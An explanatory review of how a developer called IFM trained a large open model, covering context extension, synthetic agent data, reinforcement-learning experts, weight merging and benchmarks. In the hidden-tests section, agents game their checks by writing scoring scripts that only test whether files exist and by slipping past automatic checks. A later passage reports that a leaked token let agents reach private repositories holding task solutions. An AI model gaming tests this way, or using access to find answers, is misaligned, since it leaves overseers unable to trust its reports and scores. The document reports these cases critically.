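Mid-training lengthened the context window in steps, while the data shifted towards long documents, reasoning and agent work.

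| Stage | Context | Steps | Tokens | RoPE base | Restarts | Rollbacks | Spike episodes | Loss, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32K | 32,500 | 1.09T | 1 million | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0.81 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 128K | 15,000 | 0.50T | 10 million | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.51 to 0.46 |
| 3 | 512K | 3,500 | 0.12T | 10 million | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.47 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 512K | 6,000 | 0.20T | 10 million | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 to 0.41 |

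As with the two phases of pre-training, only the change within a stage is meaningful. The drop from 0.65 to 0.51 between the first two stages happened when IFM changed both the data and the context length. A longer context by itself makes text easier to predict, because the model can see more of the preceding text.

After stage 1, IFM left the learning rate at 10% of its peak to keep training stable as the context grew. The spikes in stages 2 and 3 barely crossed the threshold, with scores of 5.0 to 5.8, and the only rollback after stage 1 went back 628 steps. The lower rate may explain this stability, though the data had also changed.

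Batches stayed at about 34 million tokens as sequences got longer, so the number of sequences per batch fell from 4,096 in pre-training to 64 in stages 3 and 4. A single server's GPUs couldn't process a 512K-token sequence efficiently, so IFM split each one into four parts that different groups of GPUs processed together. The two full-length stages used 0.32 trillion tokens, less than 2% of all training tokens up to that point.

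The model also needed slower rotations in its rotary position embedding to tell distant positions apart. A pair of numbers that rotates by $\theta^{-i/32}$ per token completes a full turn after

$$2\pi \cdot \theta^{i/32}\ \text{tokens}$$

After a full turn, the pair is back at its starting angle, so a distance of one turn gives the same angle as a distance of zero. With the pre-training base $\theta$ of 500,000, only 4 of the 32 pairs would take more than 524,288 tokens to complete a turn, compared with 9 at a base of 10 million. The higher base therefore lets more pairs give each distance within the window a unique angle.

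### How well the flagship uses long context

IFM tested the flagship during mid-training with RULER, a benchmark of questions about long synthetic texts. In the simplest tasks, the model has to find a fact hidden in a large amount of unrelated text. Some harder tasks require it to combine information from several places.

| Average RULER score | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
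| After stage 1 | 98.37 | 97.62 | 97.19 | – | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 98.24 | 97.61 | 97.32 | 97.21 | 95.22 | – |
| After stage 3 | 98.43 | 97.55 | 97.04 | 96.54 | 94.22 | 90.65 |

The flagship still scored 90.65 at 128K, where the 7B had fallen to 76.90. Training at 512K had little effect on scores at shorter lengths. The scores at 32K and 64K fell by 0.7 and 1.0 points between stages 2 and 3, which could be a small side effect of the longer window or noise.

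These tests stop at 128K, a quarter of the advertised window. IFM says it tested each checkpoint only up to the context length used to train it, but by the end of stage 3 the model had already trained on sequences of 512K. The error rate grew by about two thirds each time the length doubled, from 3.5% at 32K to 5.8% at 64K and 9.4% at 128K. If that trend continued, the score at 512K would be about 75.

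That extrapolation could easily be too pessimistic, because stage 4 trained the model on another 0.2 trillion tokens at full length. It could also be too optimistic for real work, where the relevant passages are harder to recognise than a planted fact. The RULER scores predate stage 4 and all of post-training, so they describe an earlier checkpoint than the one people download.

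## Data made to teach agent work

IFM added records of agent work to the training data at the start of mid-training, when the context window grew from 8K to 32K tokens. Many developers save such data for post-training. One practical reason for IFM's timing is that the coding trajectories in its collection average about 30,000 tokens, which fits in a 32K window but not an 8K one. IFM also expects a model that has seen many kinds of behaviour to gain more from reinforcement learning, which can only reward successes that occur. *K2-V2* describes the same approach for the predecessor, with reasoning, long texts and tool use added throughout training. IFM reports no run in which it held the agent data back, so it is unknown how much the early start helped.

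Mid-training and fine-tuning together used 2.24 trillion tokens, so the 1.17 trillion in IFM's collection could fill only about half of that without repetition. The mix also included long documents from the pre-training corpus. *K2-Horizon* gives sizes for the main sets:

| Data | Items | Tokens | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one long document | 6.48M | 211B | 33K |
| Real code changes with added reasoning | 14.6M | 181B | 12K |
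| Research conversations | 1.84M | 116B | 63K |
| Coding tasks solved by an agent | 2.3M | 70B | 30K |
| Office work | 0.65M | 52B | 80K |
| Questions across several documents | 0.05M | 6B | 130K |
| Web browsing | 0.05M | 1.5B | 33K |

### Coding tasks from pull requests

Much of the coding data comes from pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, usually with a description and sometimes a discussion. IFM kept only accepted pull requests that changed one to fifteen files.

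Pull requests show what a developer changed but rarely the reasoning behind it. IFM had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B write the missing reasoning before each change, but all the code in these documents is real.

For the agent tasks, GPT-OSS-120B read a pull request and described its goal as a new assignment, without mentioning the pull request. IFM controlled the difficulty with five levels of hints:

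- **Bare:** one to three sentences, like a chat message
- **Concise:** a title and a short description
- **Standard:** also a rough plan and pointers to the setup files
- **Guided:** also a step-by-step plan and advice on testing
- **Detailed:** also the relevant files, functions and design decisions

Small changes got one of the first two levels 65% of the time, and large changes got one of the last two equally often. This mattered because IFM didn't check the solutions, so a task that was too hard would probably add a wrong one to the training data. A task that was too easy would teach little.

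Qwen3.5 then solved the tasks in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. Each run took place in an isolated sandbox that held the project as it was before the change. These runs produced the 2.3 million coding trajectories.

IFM varied the training tasks in many ways but put every project in the same folder, `/workspace`. The model learned to look there, and kept doing so in tests where the project was somewhere else. On tasks that didn't name the folder, it needed twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%.

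IFM corrected the data only for the last of the four mid-training stages, when about 90% of mid-training was already done. It varied the folders and added a step in which the agent checks where it is. IFM doesn't report a pass rate after the correction. In other pipelines, it also randomized details such as tool names, parameter order and the system prompt.

### Coding tasks with hidden tests

For reinforcement learning, each coding task also needed a scoring program. IFM had an agent running Qwen3.5 install the project's software and write a script to run its tests. IFM accepted the result only if the script failed on the original code and passed with the developer's real change.

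The agent often took shortcuts, such as writing a script that only checks whether certain files exist, which can meet both conditions without running any tests. IFM added automatic checks for such tricks, but agents found ways around them, so another language model now reads each script and its output. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and IFM used the 38,000 it rated as high quality for reinforcement learning.

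However, none of the flagship's five reinforcement-learning experts specialised in software engineering. The flagship probably learned from these tasks mainly through fine-tuning, for which IFM collected successful solutions.

### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It inspired two IFM pipelines that produce office tasks.

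The first starts from documents on public websites. IFM searched for files related to 89 occupations, including all of those in GDPval, and kept about 115,000, more than half of them PDFs. For each task, a program draws the occupation, the kind of work, the difficulty and the files to deliver. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then writes a matching request. For example, given a trucking association's table of freight rates, it might write a memo in which a manager asks for a one-page summary and a spreadsheet comparing routes.

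Other models solve the task and create the requested files. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced two thirds of the 329,000 trajectories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, produced the rest. In some runs, another model plays the manager and asks for revisions.

The second pipeline uses office files from the same GitHub projects as the coding data. IFM found 1.3 million of them and turned the suitable ones into 170,520 tasks. Kimi K2.6 reads a file and proposes ways a task based on it could vary. A separate program chooses among these at random to keep the tasks varied. Kimi K2.6 then writes the manager's email assigning the task and, in a separate run, does the work. IFM trained on 166,000 records of writing tasks and 155,000 of solving them.

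### Search

IFM created research conversations to teach the model to answer broad questions from several sources. A language model first expanded queries from MS MARCO, a public collection, into 3.83 million questions on matters such as causes, comparisons and practical uses. An agent then searched IFM's own index of web documents, read some of them and discussed its findings with a simulated user. The software rejected repeated or nearly identical searches and gave the agent the reason, so the recorded conversations include examples of the agent trying something different.

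A second pipeline makes questions with short answers that take several searches to find. It follows links between Wikipedia articles, for example from a little-known engineer to a bridge and then to a famous city. The question names only the city and asks who designed a certain bridge there, so the solver has to work back to the engineer. The hardest questions have six links and replace four of the names along the way with descriptions.

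IFM filtered the questions by difficulty. A strong model without search had to fail all eight of its attempts, which shows that the answer requires looking something up. An agent with search had to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but not too often. IFM used the remaining questions to train its search expert.

### Tool use

IFM generated small software environments to teach tool use. Given only a subject such as flight booking, a language model designs a database, fills it with records and writes functions that an agent can call. The pipeline then identifies which functions depend on others. For instance, the function that changes a flight might need a booking number that another function finds.

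Each task follows a path through these dependencies, so it can't require a function that doesn't exist. The pipeline sets up the database so that the task is possible and adds similar-looking records as distractions. It also writes a reference solution and a checking program. The solution must run, and the checker must reject the initial database and accept the one the solution produces. This rules out a checker that accepts everything, but the solution and the checker could still be based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

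IFM also wrote workplace requests around real online tools. The live services were too unstable for large numbers of runs, so a language model simulated their replies. In some versions, the request leaves out up to three details and the agent has to ask for them.

### Learning when not to answer

The abstention data teaches the model to say that it doesn't know. A language model writes short factual questions from public texts, and IFM checks the answers against those texts. A second review looks for questions that are unclear without the source, such as how many calories are in a product whose brand or version could vary, and questions whose answers change over time. IFM replaces the answers to both kinds with "[IDK]".

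IFM then generated four responses to each question and kept only those that were fully correct or abstained. The data can therefore include abstentions on answerable questions, which makes it more cautious. If a model other than the flagship wrote the responses, the abstentions reflect that model's uncertainty, which may not match what the flagship knows.

### Examples beyond the teacher's ability

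A teacher is a model whose output is used as training data. IFM shows the teacher something different from what appears in the training example, because copying the teacher's runs directly would limit the data to what the teacher can do.

To create questions about long documents, IFM picks four good passages of up to 512 tokens from a document, and Qwen3.5 writes a question about them and answers it from the passages alone. For the training example, IFM then replaces the passages with the full document, which can be up to 512K tokens long. The answer stays correct because IFM's rules exclude questions whose answers could change with more text, such as how often something occurs.

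Reading a few passages on their own is much easier than finding them in a long document, so the teacher's answer should be more reliable than if it had seen the whole document. But because the teacher was given the passages, its recorded reasoning doesn't show how to find them. Also, only about 2% of these conversations are longer than 128K tokens.

The research conversations grow to as much as 512K tokens in a similar way. The teacher receives at most the latest 100,000 tokens, along with the opening messages. Its own short summaries preserve earlier findings.

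To make training data for long coding sessions, IFM gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a series of pull requests from one project, in their original order. Each pull request started a new session that contained the code written so far and a summary of the earlier work. IFM then removed the summaries and joined the sessions into one conversation of 3 to 27 requests. The flagship was therefore trained on the whole history, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash never had it in context.

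### An adviser that knows the solution

Coding agents often fail because they stop too early, for example after fixing the most obvious fault and running only one test. IFM therefore added an adviser, a second language model that has the reference solution and the hidden tests. It reviews the work whenever the agent tries to finish and, in some runs, also at regular intervals.

At each step $t$, the solver drafts a response $\tilde{y}_t$. The response that goes into the record is

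$$y_t = \begin{cases} \tilde{y}_t & \text{without a review, or if the adviser accepts the draft} \\ \hat{y}_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h_t, c_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is the solver, $x$ the task, $h_t$ the record so far and $c_t$ a cue from the adviser. The solver doesn't receive the reference solution, so the solution can influence the new response $\hat{y}_t$ only through the cue. The adviser may use the solution to choose what to point out, but the cue may mention only facts the solver could already see.

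When a model allows it, IFM writes the cue in the first person and inserts it at the start of the solver's next reasoning. A cue might read, "I've only tried this with one file, and I haven't checked what happens if it's empty." The solver still has to run the check and find the correction. IFM discards the rejected draft and uses automatic checks and other models to look for leaked information.

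IFM first ran the solver alone on 168,990 tasks, then repeated the failed ones with the adviser:

| | Tasks with a successful trajectory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 91,466 | 54.1% |
| After repeating failures with the adviser | 123,420 | 73.0% |

The adviser runs solved 41% of the previously failed tasks. The gain was largest on one set of terminal tasks, where the share solved rose from 30.5% to 66.9%. On science and mathematics tasks, the share started at 87.4% and rose by only 2.7 points.

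These figures measure how much training data the method yields. They don't isolate the adviser's effect, because a second attempt without it would also have solved some of the failed tasks. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts. It is also unclear how well the flagship learns to raise such doubts itself. In the training examples, the doubts come at the right moment because the adviser had the solution.

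### Dependence on other laboratories' models

IFM considers a strong teacher essential. It used Qwen3.5 for much of the mid-training data and mainly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for fine-tuning. It says that the newer teachers improved the flagship but doesn't say by how much. (Moonshot's Kimi K2 models are unrelated to IFM's K2 series, despite the name.)

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, describes a shift in the field from imitating fixed data to learning through interaction. IFM used both methods, with reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning after it. The fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, so imitation played a large part in shaping the finished model.

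Teacher models also pass on their quirks. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash often referred in their reasoning to a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody had asked for, and 9.2% of examples in one snapshot of IFM's synthetic data contained such a reference. Many teachers also called themselves Claude or ChatGPT. IFM wrote a program that rejects these examples, as well as those with endless loops or calls to undeclared tools. Before IFM added a check for whether the screen ever changed, one agent repeated the same empty action 819 times in a stuck terminal, with new reasoning each time.

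The program can only find faults that someone has thought to check for. It mostly checks form and repetition, so a teacher model's factual errors or poor working methods would usually pass. IFM's openness also doesn't extend to the teacher models, so outsiders can read the pipelines but can't trace a behavior of the flagship back through Kimi K3 to the data that produced it.

IFM's main comparison of the flagship with its rivals leaves out Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it doesn't show how close the flagship came to its teachers or whether it beat them anywhere.

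### Training tasks that resemble the benchmarks

Several pipelines produce tasks much like those in the benchmarks that IFM later used to test the flagship:

| Benchmark | Related training data | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office work | Occupations, type of task and, in some runs, the harness |
| AA-LCR | Questions across several documents | Overall design |
| AA-Omniscience | Abstention questions | The prompt |
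| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal tasks for fine-tuning | The harness |

GDPval-AA is the version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, which also created AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. For the data modelled on AA-LCR, IFM collects 3 to 24 related documents, such as one company's reports from successive quarters, and asks a question that requires combining them. It then tries to answer the question from each required document alone and rejects the question if any one of them is enough. This left 47,653 verified examples.

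Practising a type of task is different from seeing the test questions, and if the flagship has learned to compare company reports, that skill is useful outside AA-LCR too. But some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, as the `/workspace` failure shows. The model would have looked much better than it was if IFM had tested it only on projects in that folder. Rival developers may train on similar tasks without saying so, so the resemblance doesn't necessarily give IFM an unfair advantage, but it makes these scores weaker evidence of how the flagship would handle unfamiliar work.

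The training data could also include solutions to some coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark in IFM's comparison. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real changes to software projects, many of them public. The selection rules that IFM lists for pull requests don't exclude projects used in benchmarks, and IFM doesn't report removing any data that overlaps with SWE-bench Pro.

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers, so a model can score higher by abstaining when it is unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but lost many points for wrong guesses. IFM generated its abstention examples with the benchmark's own prompt, which explicitly allows the model not to answer. The flagship could therefore make fewer false claims on this test without knowing more facts. That would still be an improvement if it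 also abstained in ordinary conversations, where no prompt offers the option. Asking the same questions without that prompt would show whether it does.

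## Reinforcement learning, weight merging and fine-tuning

After mid-training, IFM trained five copies of the flagship with reinforcement learning, merged them into one model and fine-tuned the result on 330 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and fine-tuning took 8.6, for a total of 13.3 days, excluding the gaps between stages. The copies trained in parallel, so the 4.7 days are the length of the longest path. The merge took a few minutes.

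IFM calls the five copies experts. Each is a complete 375-billion-parameter model, unlike the 192 small routed experts in each MoE layer. They specialise in search, knowledge work (office tasks), tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention.

*K2-Horizon* gives two reasons for training the experts separately. Training one model on all five kinds of task can improve one domain at the expense of another and spread bad habits, although it would also let the model use a skill from one domain in the others straight away. Separate training also meant that different teams could work on different clusters with their own settings. IFM reports no run that trained on all five together for comparison.

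### The learning rule

IFM used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts with better rewards more likely. The advantage of attempt $i$ measures how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 8 of 32 attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all attempts get the same reward, none is better or worse than the average, so IFM discards the group.

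Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $q$ for the task, $G$ for the number of attempts and $o_i$ for the text of attempt $i$. $T_i$ is the set of positions in that text that the model wrote, so the model doesn't train on search results or other tool output. $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ after the task and the tokens before it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and groups of attempts. Dividing by $|T_i|$, the number of tokens the model wrote, gives a long attempt the same total weight as a short one.

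The factor $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for tokens generated with outdated weights. An agent run can last so long that the trainer updates the weights several times before the run ends. IFM loads the new weights between two model calls and lets the run continue, so one trajectory can contain tokens from several versions of the model. For each token, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability under the trainer's weights divided by the probability under the weights that produced it, capped at 2. IFM drops a trajectory if any token comes from a version more than five updates old.

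When a sandbox crashes during an attempt, IFM drops the whole group of attempts. Scoring the crash as zero would teach the model that a good approach had failed. Removing only the crashed attempt would leave a biased sample, because crashes are more common in long runs.

### Five environments and their rewards

| Expert | Environment | Reward | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Live web search, a page reader and an index of 26 million Wikipedia passages | A language model compares the answer with the correct one | 32 |
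| Knowledge work | A sandbox with files, code and a command line | A language model grades the finished files | 32 |
| Tool use | Software with a live database, sometimes with a simulated user | Checks of the final database, plus grades from a language model | 128 |
| Scientific reasoning | None, a single answer | Fixed rules where possible, otherwise GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 16 |
| Instruction following | None, a single reply | Automatic checks of each requirement, or a language model with a list of criteria | 8 |

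Most of the tasks for the first three came from the agent data pipelines, and IFM again varied tool names and prompts for search and knowledge work.

The knowledge-work expert improved most on its training tasks, where its average reward rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. IFM also subtracted points for malformed tool calls, repeated calls and calls to tools that don't exist. With these penalties included, the average rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, so about half of that increase came from making fewer such calls. The share of runs with an invalid call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, almost entirely in the first 30 steps.

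For knowledge work, reinforcement learning mostly made the expert more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%, so it also learned to solve some tasks it previously could not.

The tool-use expert's score rose from 47.3% to 53.0% in 100 steps. Only 81 of its 4.74 million calls were malformed, so this smaller gain probably came from solving the tasks better rather than from better formatting.

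The search expert's apparent gain is doubtful. Its reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8% and stayed flat after step 20, but this average excludes runs that exceeded the 96K context limit. The share of runs cut off at the limit rose from 14.3% to 22.4%. If those runs count as failures, the reward rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. About 84% of a typical search trajectory was tool output, so the expert was running out of room for search results. A longer window might have let it improve further.

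IFM gives no reward curves for the other two experts. For the scientific reasoning expert, it removed problems that the starting model solved in at least seven of eight attempts and kept the 7,500 hardest of the rest, mainly in mathematics, science and coding. The last expert trained on 15,000 prompts, half about following instructions and half about factual recall.

Half the recall questions are answerable, and on the other half the model should abstain. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.25 and a wrong answer 0. On the others, abstaining earns 1 and any answer earns 0. Always abstaining would therefore earn 0.625 on average, while always answering would earn at most 0.5, so a model that can't tell the two kinds apart does better by abstaining. To average more than 0.625, it has to recognise which questions are answerable.

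A security mistake may have distorted some rewards. IFM put a GitHub access token in its sandboxes to allow more requests, and at first the token also gave access to IFM's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks. IFM doesn't say which training runs this affected.

### How ISO-RAM merges the experts

IFM merged the experts with a combination of two published methods. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, proposed the first, ISO-merger. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits any weight matrix into three parts:

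$$W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^\top$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the directions in the input that the matrix responds to, and the columns of $U_0$ are the matching directions in the output. The singular values in $\Sigma_0$ are the strengths of the responses. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly changes these strengths. When they put the original values back into a trained model, it kept most of what it had gained. ISO-merger therefore keeps $\Sigma_0$ from the starting model and merges only the directions:

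1. It decomposes each expert's matrix in the same way and aligns the signs with the starting model's, because two matching directions can both flip without changing the matrix. It then subtracts $U_0$ and $V_0$ from the expert's directions, which gives the changes $\Delta U_i$ and $\Delta V_i$ for expert $i$.
2. It projects these changes onto the tangent space, which keeps the part that rotates the directions, and discards changes to the weakest directions (the last 10% by default).
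3. It gives each expert a coefficient $c_i$ that corrects for overlap with the other experts.
4. It adds everything up and uses the polar function to find the nearest set of perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$U_\star = \text{polar}\Big(U_0 + \sum_i c_i \Delta U_i\Big), \quad V_\star = \text{polar}\Big(V_0 + \sum_i c_i \Delta V_i\Big), \quad W_\star = U_\star \Sigma_0 V_\star^\top$$

For two experts whose changes are equally large, the coefficients depend on how much the changes overlap. If the changes have nothing in common, both coefficients are 1 and the method adds the changes in full. If the changes are identical, both coefficients are 0.5, so the method applies the change once instead of twice. With a 50% overlap, both are 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and each expert's change keeps its full strength because 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1.

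The second method, RAM, comes from Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. It works on individual weights. If $\tau_{i,j}$ is expert $i$'s change to weight $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of experts that changed this weight by more than 0.00001, the merged weight is

$$W_{\star,j} = W_{0,j} + \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{i \in A_j} \tau_{i,j}$$

A weight that no expert changed keeps its original value. In an invented example with five experts, the difference from ordinary averaging looks like this:

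| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search expert's change | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Tool-use expert's change | 0 | −0.004 |
| Other three experts' changes | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all five | +0.002 | +0.0012 |
| RAM | +0.010 | +0.003 |

Ordinary averaging would leave only a fifth of the search expert's change to the first weight. Yuan and colleagues found many such weights in models trained for different tasks. Training changed only 3.2% of the weights in their coding model, compared with 54.3% in a model trained on long-context memory.

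IFM used ISO-merger for the attention and shared-expert matrices, which process every token, so all five domain experts change them. It used RAM for everything else, including the routed experts. Based on the parameter counts, ISO-merger handled about 2% of the stored weights, but nearly a third of the weights used for each token. Extending ISO-merger to the routed experts brought no measurable gain.

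IFM also checked whether the flagship's experts met the assumptions of ISO-merger. Rebuilding an expert's matrices with the original singular values lost a median of only 1.4% of its change. However, a small random change would lose a similar share, about $1/\sqrt{6144}$ or 1.3%, because all of these matrices measure 6,144 on their longer side. The method also assumes that the changes are small, and the directions had moved by a median of only 1.6° to 3.8°, depending on the expert.

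### What survived the merge

| Benchmark | Before RL | Domain expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use in banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
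| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

The clearest loss was in tool use, where the merged model kept 8.5 points of the expert's 13-point gain on τ³-Banking, about two thirds. It kept 4.1 points of the 4.6-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, and the half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

On the other benchmarks, the merged model did better than the relevant domain expert. The largest improvement was in non-hallucination, the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. IFM suggests that skills from one expert helped in the domains of others. That is plausible for BrowseComp, where following instructions and making valid tool calls both help. It is less clear why the merged model abstains so much more often than the only expert trained to abstain, and IFM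 doesn't explain it.

IFM also counts Terminal-Bench as an example of transfer, since no expert was trained on such tasks. But the knowledge-work expert was trained using code and a command line, so the skills weren't entirely new.

*K2-Horizon* reports no comparison with simpler merging methods at this scale. The evidence favoring ISO-merger and RAM over the alternatives comes from small models. Task Arithmetic, the simplest of these methods, adds scaled copies of the experts' weight changes to the starting model. TIES first removes small changes and resolves sign conflicts between the experts.

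| Average score | Zhu and colleagues, 7B, three experts | Zhu and colleagues, 1.5B, two experts | Yuan and colleagues, 7B, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 61.89 | 41.93 | 58.28 |
| TIES | 62.37 | 43.52 | 60.02 |
| RAM | 62.88 | 43.51 | 64.82 |
| ISO-merger | 63.80 | 44.38 | – |

The size of the advantage varies widely between studies. Yuan and colleagues put RAM 6.5 points ahead of Task Arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues found a gap of only 1 point with the same starting model and three domains, but partly different tests. The averages can also hide losses in single domains. In the three-expert test by Zhu and colleagues, Task Arithmetic kept 92.9% of the memory expert's score, while ISO-merger kept 99.5%.

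Yuan and colleagues left open whether RAM would work above 70 billion parameters, and expected more conflicts as the number of experts grew. IFM's merge of five much larger models is encouraging on both points, but it doesn't show that the elaborate method was necessary, because a plain average might have done almost as well.

### Fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens

The fine-tuning demonstrations targeted weaknesses that IFM had found in the merged model. IFM names only one of these weaknesses, unfamiliar harness formats, and doesn't say how much data went to each.

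In the first phase, IFM trained the model on 280 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, using both successful and failed trajectories. In the second, it trained again on only the successful ones for 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to 10% of its peak. IFM kept most settings from the last stage of mid-training. The two phases together used more tokens than that stage, which had used about 200 billion.

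### How the agent's behaviour changed

The effects of the stages are clearest on Terminal-Bench 2.1, because IFM examined the model's behaviour there as well as its score. The benchmark's harness, Terminus-2, gives the agent a live terminal that stays open between commands. When a command hangs, the agent must decide whether to wait or intervene.

| | End of mid-training | Merged model | Released model |
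|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Runs with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
| Replies rejected for their format, per run | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
| Turns per run | 43.6 | – | 24.9 |

An interrupt loop is a series of at least five turns in which the agent keeps trying to stop or exit something. Reinforcement learning made these loops less repetitive but not much rarer. At the end of mid-training, 61.8% of consecutive turns in a loop repeated the same commands exactly, and in 57 runs the agent repeated whole blocks of reasoning word for word, up to 76 times in a row. After the merge, the agent still got stuck but tried different commands, and only 0.3% of the turns in loops were exact repeats.

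Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops by teaching the agent to wait. About half of the merged model's repeated commands were waits, so this habit had begun to appear during reinforcement learning. In the released model, nearly all repeated commands are waits. The training data make the cause fairly clear. In the Terminus-2 examples used for fine-tuning, the agent waits in 70.1% of turns that follow unchanged output. It never waits in the 446 such turns in the terminal data from the last stage of mid-training.

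The format errors have a similar explanation. Terminus-2 accepts commands only in a particular JSON structure, which the model hadn't practised before fine-tuning. Rejections fell to 0.96 per run after the first phase and to 0.11 after the second. IFM changed both the data and the learning rate between the phases, so the second drop doesn't show that selecting successful trajectories helped.

The released model also spends fewer of its turns on checks such as running tests (11.7%, down from 17.4%), and more of its file operations are reads. Checking less does not necessarily mean the model is careless, since Anthropic's Fable-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 check about as often as the released model, pass 80.4% and 78.2% of the time, and average only 11.4 turns.

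Some of the 24-point gain from fine-tuning must come from better use of this harness, and some probably comes from better programming. Running the merged and released models in a harness that neither was trained on would help separate the two.

### Which stage deserves the credit

Apart from chance variation, reinforcement learning caused the differences between the starting model and the five experts, because it was the only step between them. The merge caused the differences between the experts and the merged model. Fine-tuning as a whole caused the later changes, but the published scores don't show how much each of its teachers, data sets and phases contributed.

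For two benchmarks, even that last comparison is impossible. The released model's GDPval result is an Elo rating, while the merged model's is a percentage, and IFM's main comparison for the flagship has no IFBench score. On BrowseComp, fine-tuning added 4.7 points. The other comparable scores are below, with those that IFM published for the released model beside two smaller K2 Horizon models that went straight from mid-training to fine-tuning:

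| Benchmark | Flagship, merged | Flagship, released | 36B-A4B, no RL | 32B, no RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.1 | 70.2 | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| τ³-Banking | 19.5 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 24.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20.0 | 32.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 34.9 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 24.5 | 23.0 | 18.8 | 18.2 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the flagship's non-hallucination rate by making the model abstain much more often, without adding to its factual knowledge. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

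The two smaller models, which had no reinforcement learning, beat the merged flagship on everything in the table except accuracy. They had different pre-training, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that fine-tuning alone would have taken the flagship most of the way to its final scores. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model that went into fine-tuning. It is unknown whether that improvement still matters in the released model, because IFM reports no run that fine-tuned the flagship directly from the mid-training checkpoint. Such a run would take about 8.6 days on the same hardware.

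## The developer's tests of agent work and coding

IFM tested the flagship on eight agent benchmarks and four coding benchmarks, and compared it with the four open-weight and three closed models in its model card. Test conditions varied by benchmark, and some of these conditions affect the comparisons.

### How IFM ran the tests

IFM ran the flagship at high reasoning effort, the top of its three levels. GLM 5.2, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 ran at "max" and Inkling at "xhigh", but GPT 5.6 Terra ran at "high", which probably makes it look weaker than it is. In IFM's results, Luna beats Terra on seven of the nine tests with scores for both. But when Artificial Analysis ran both at max in September for its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Terra scored 42 and Luna 38. The index includes other tests, so effort may not explain the whole difference between the two comparisons.

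Four of the twelve tests (GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode) were part of that index in August. For these, IFM took the rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could and ran the flagship under the same rules. Artificial Analysis has since dropped or replaced all four.

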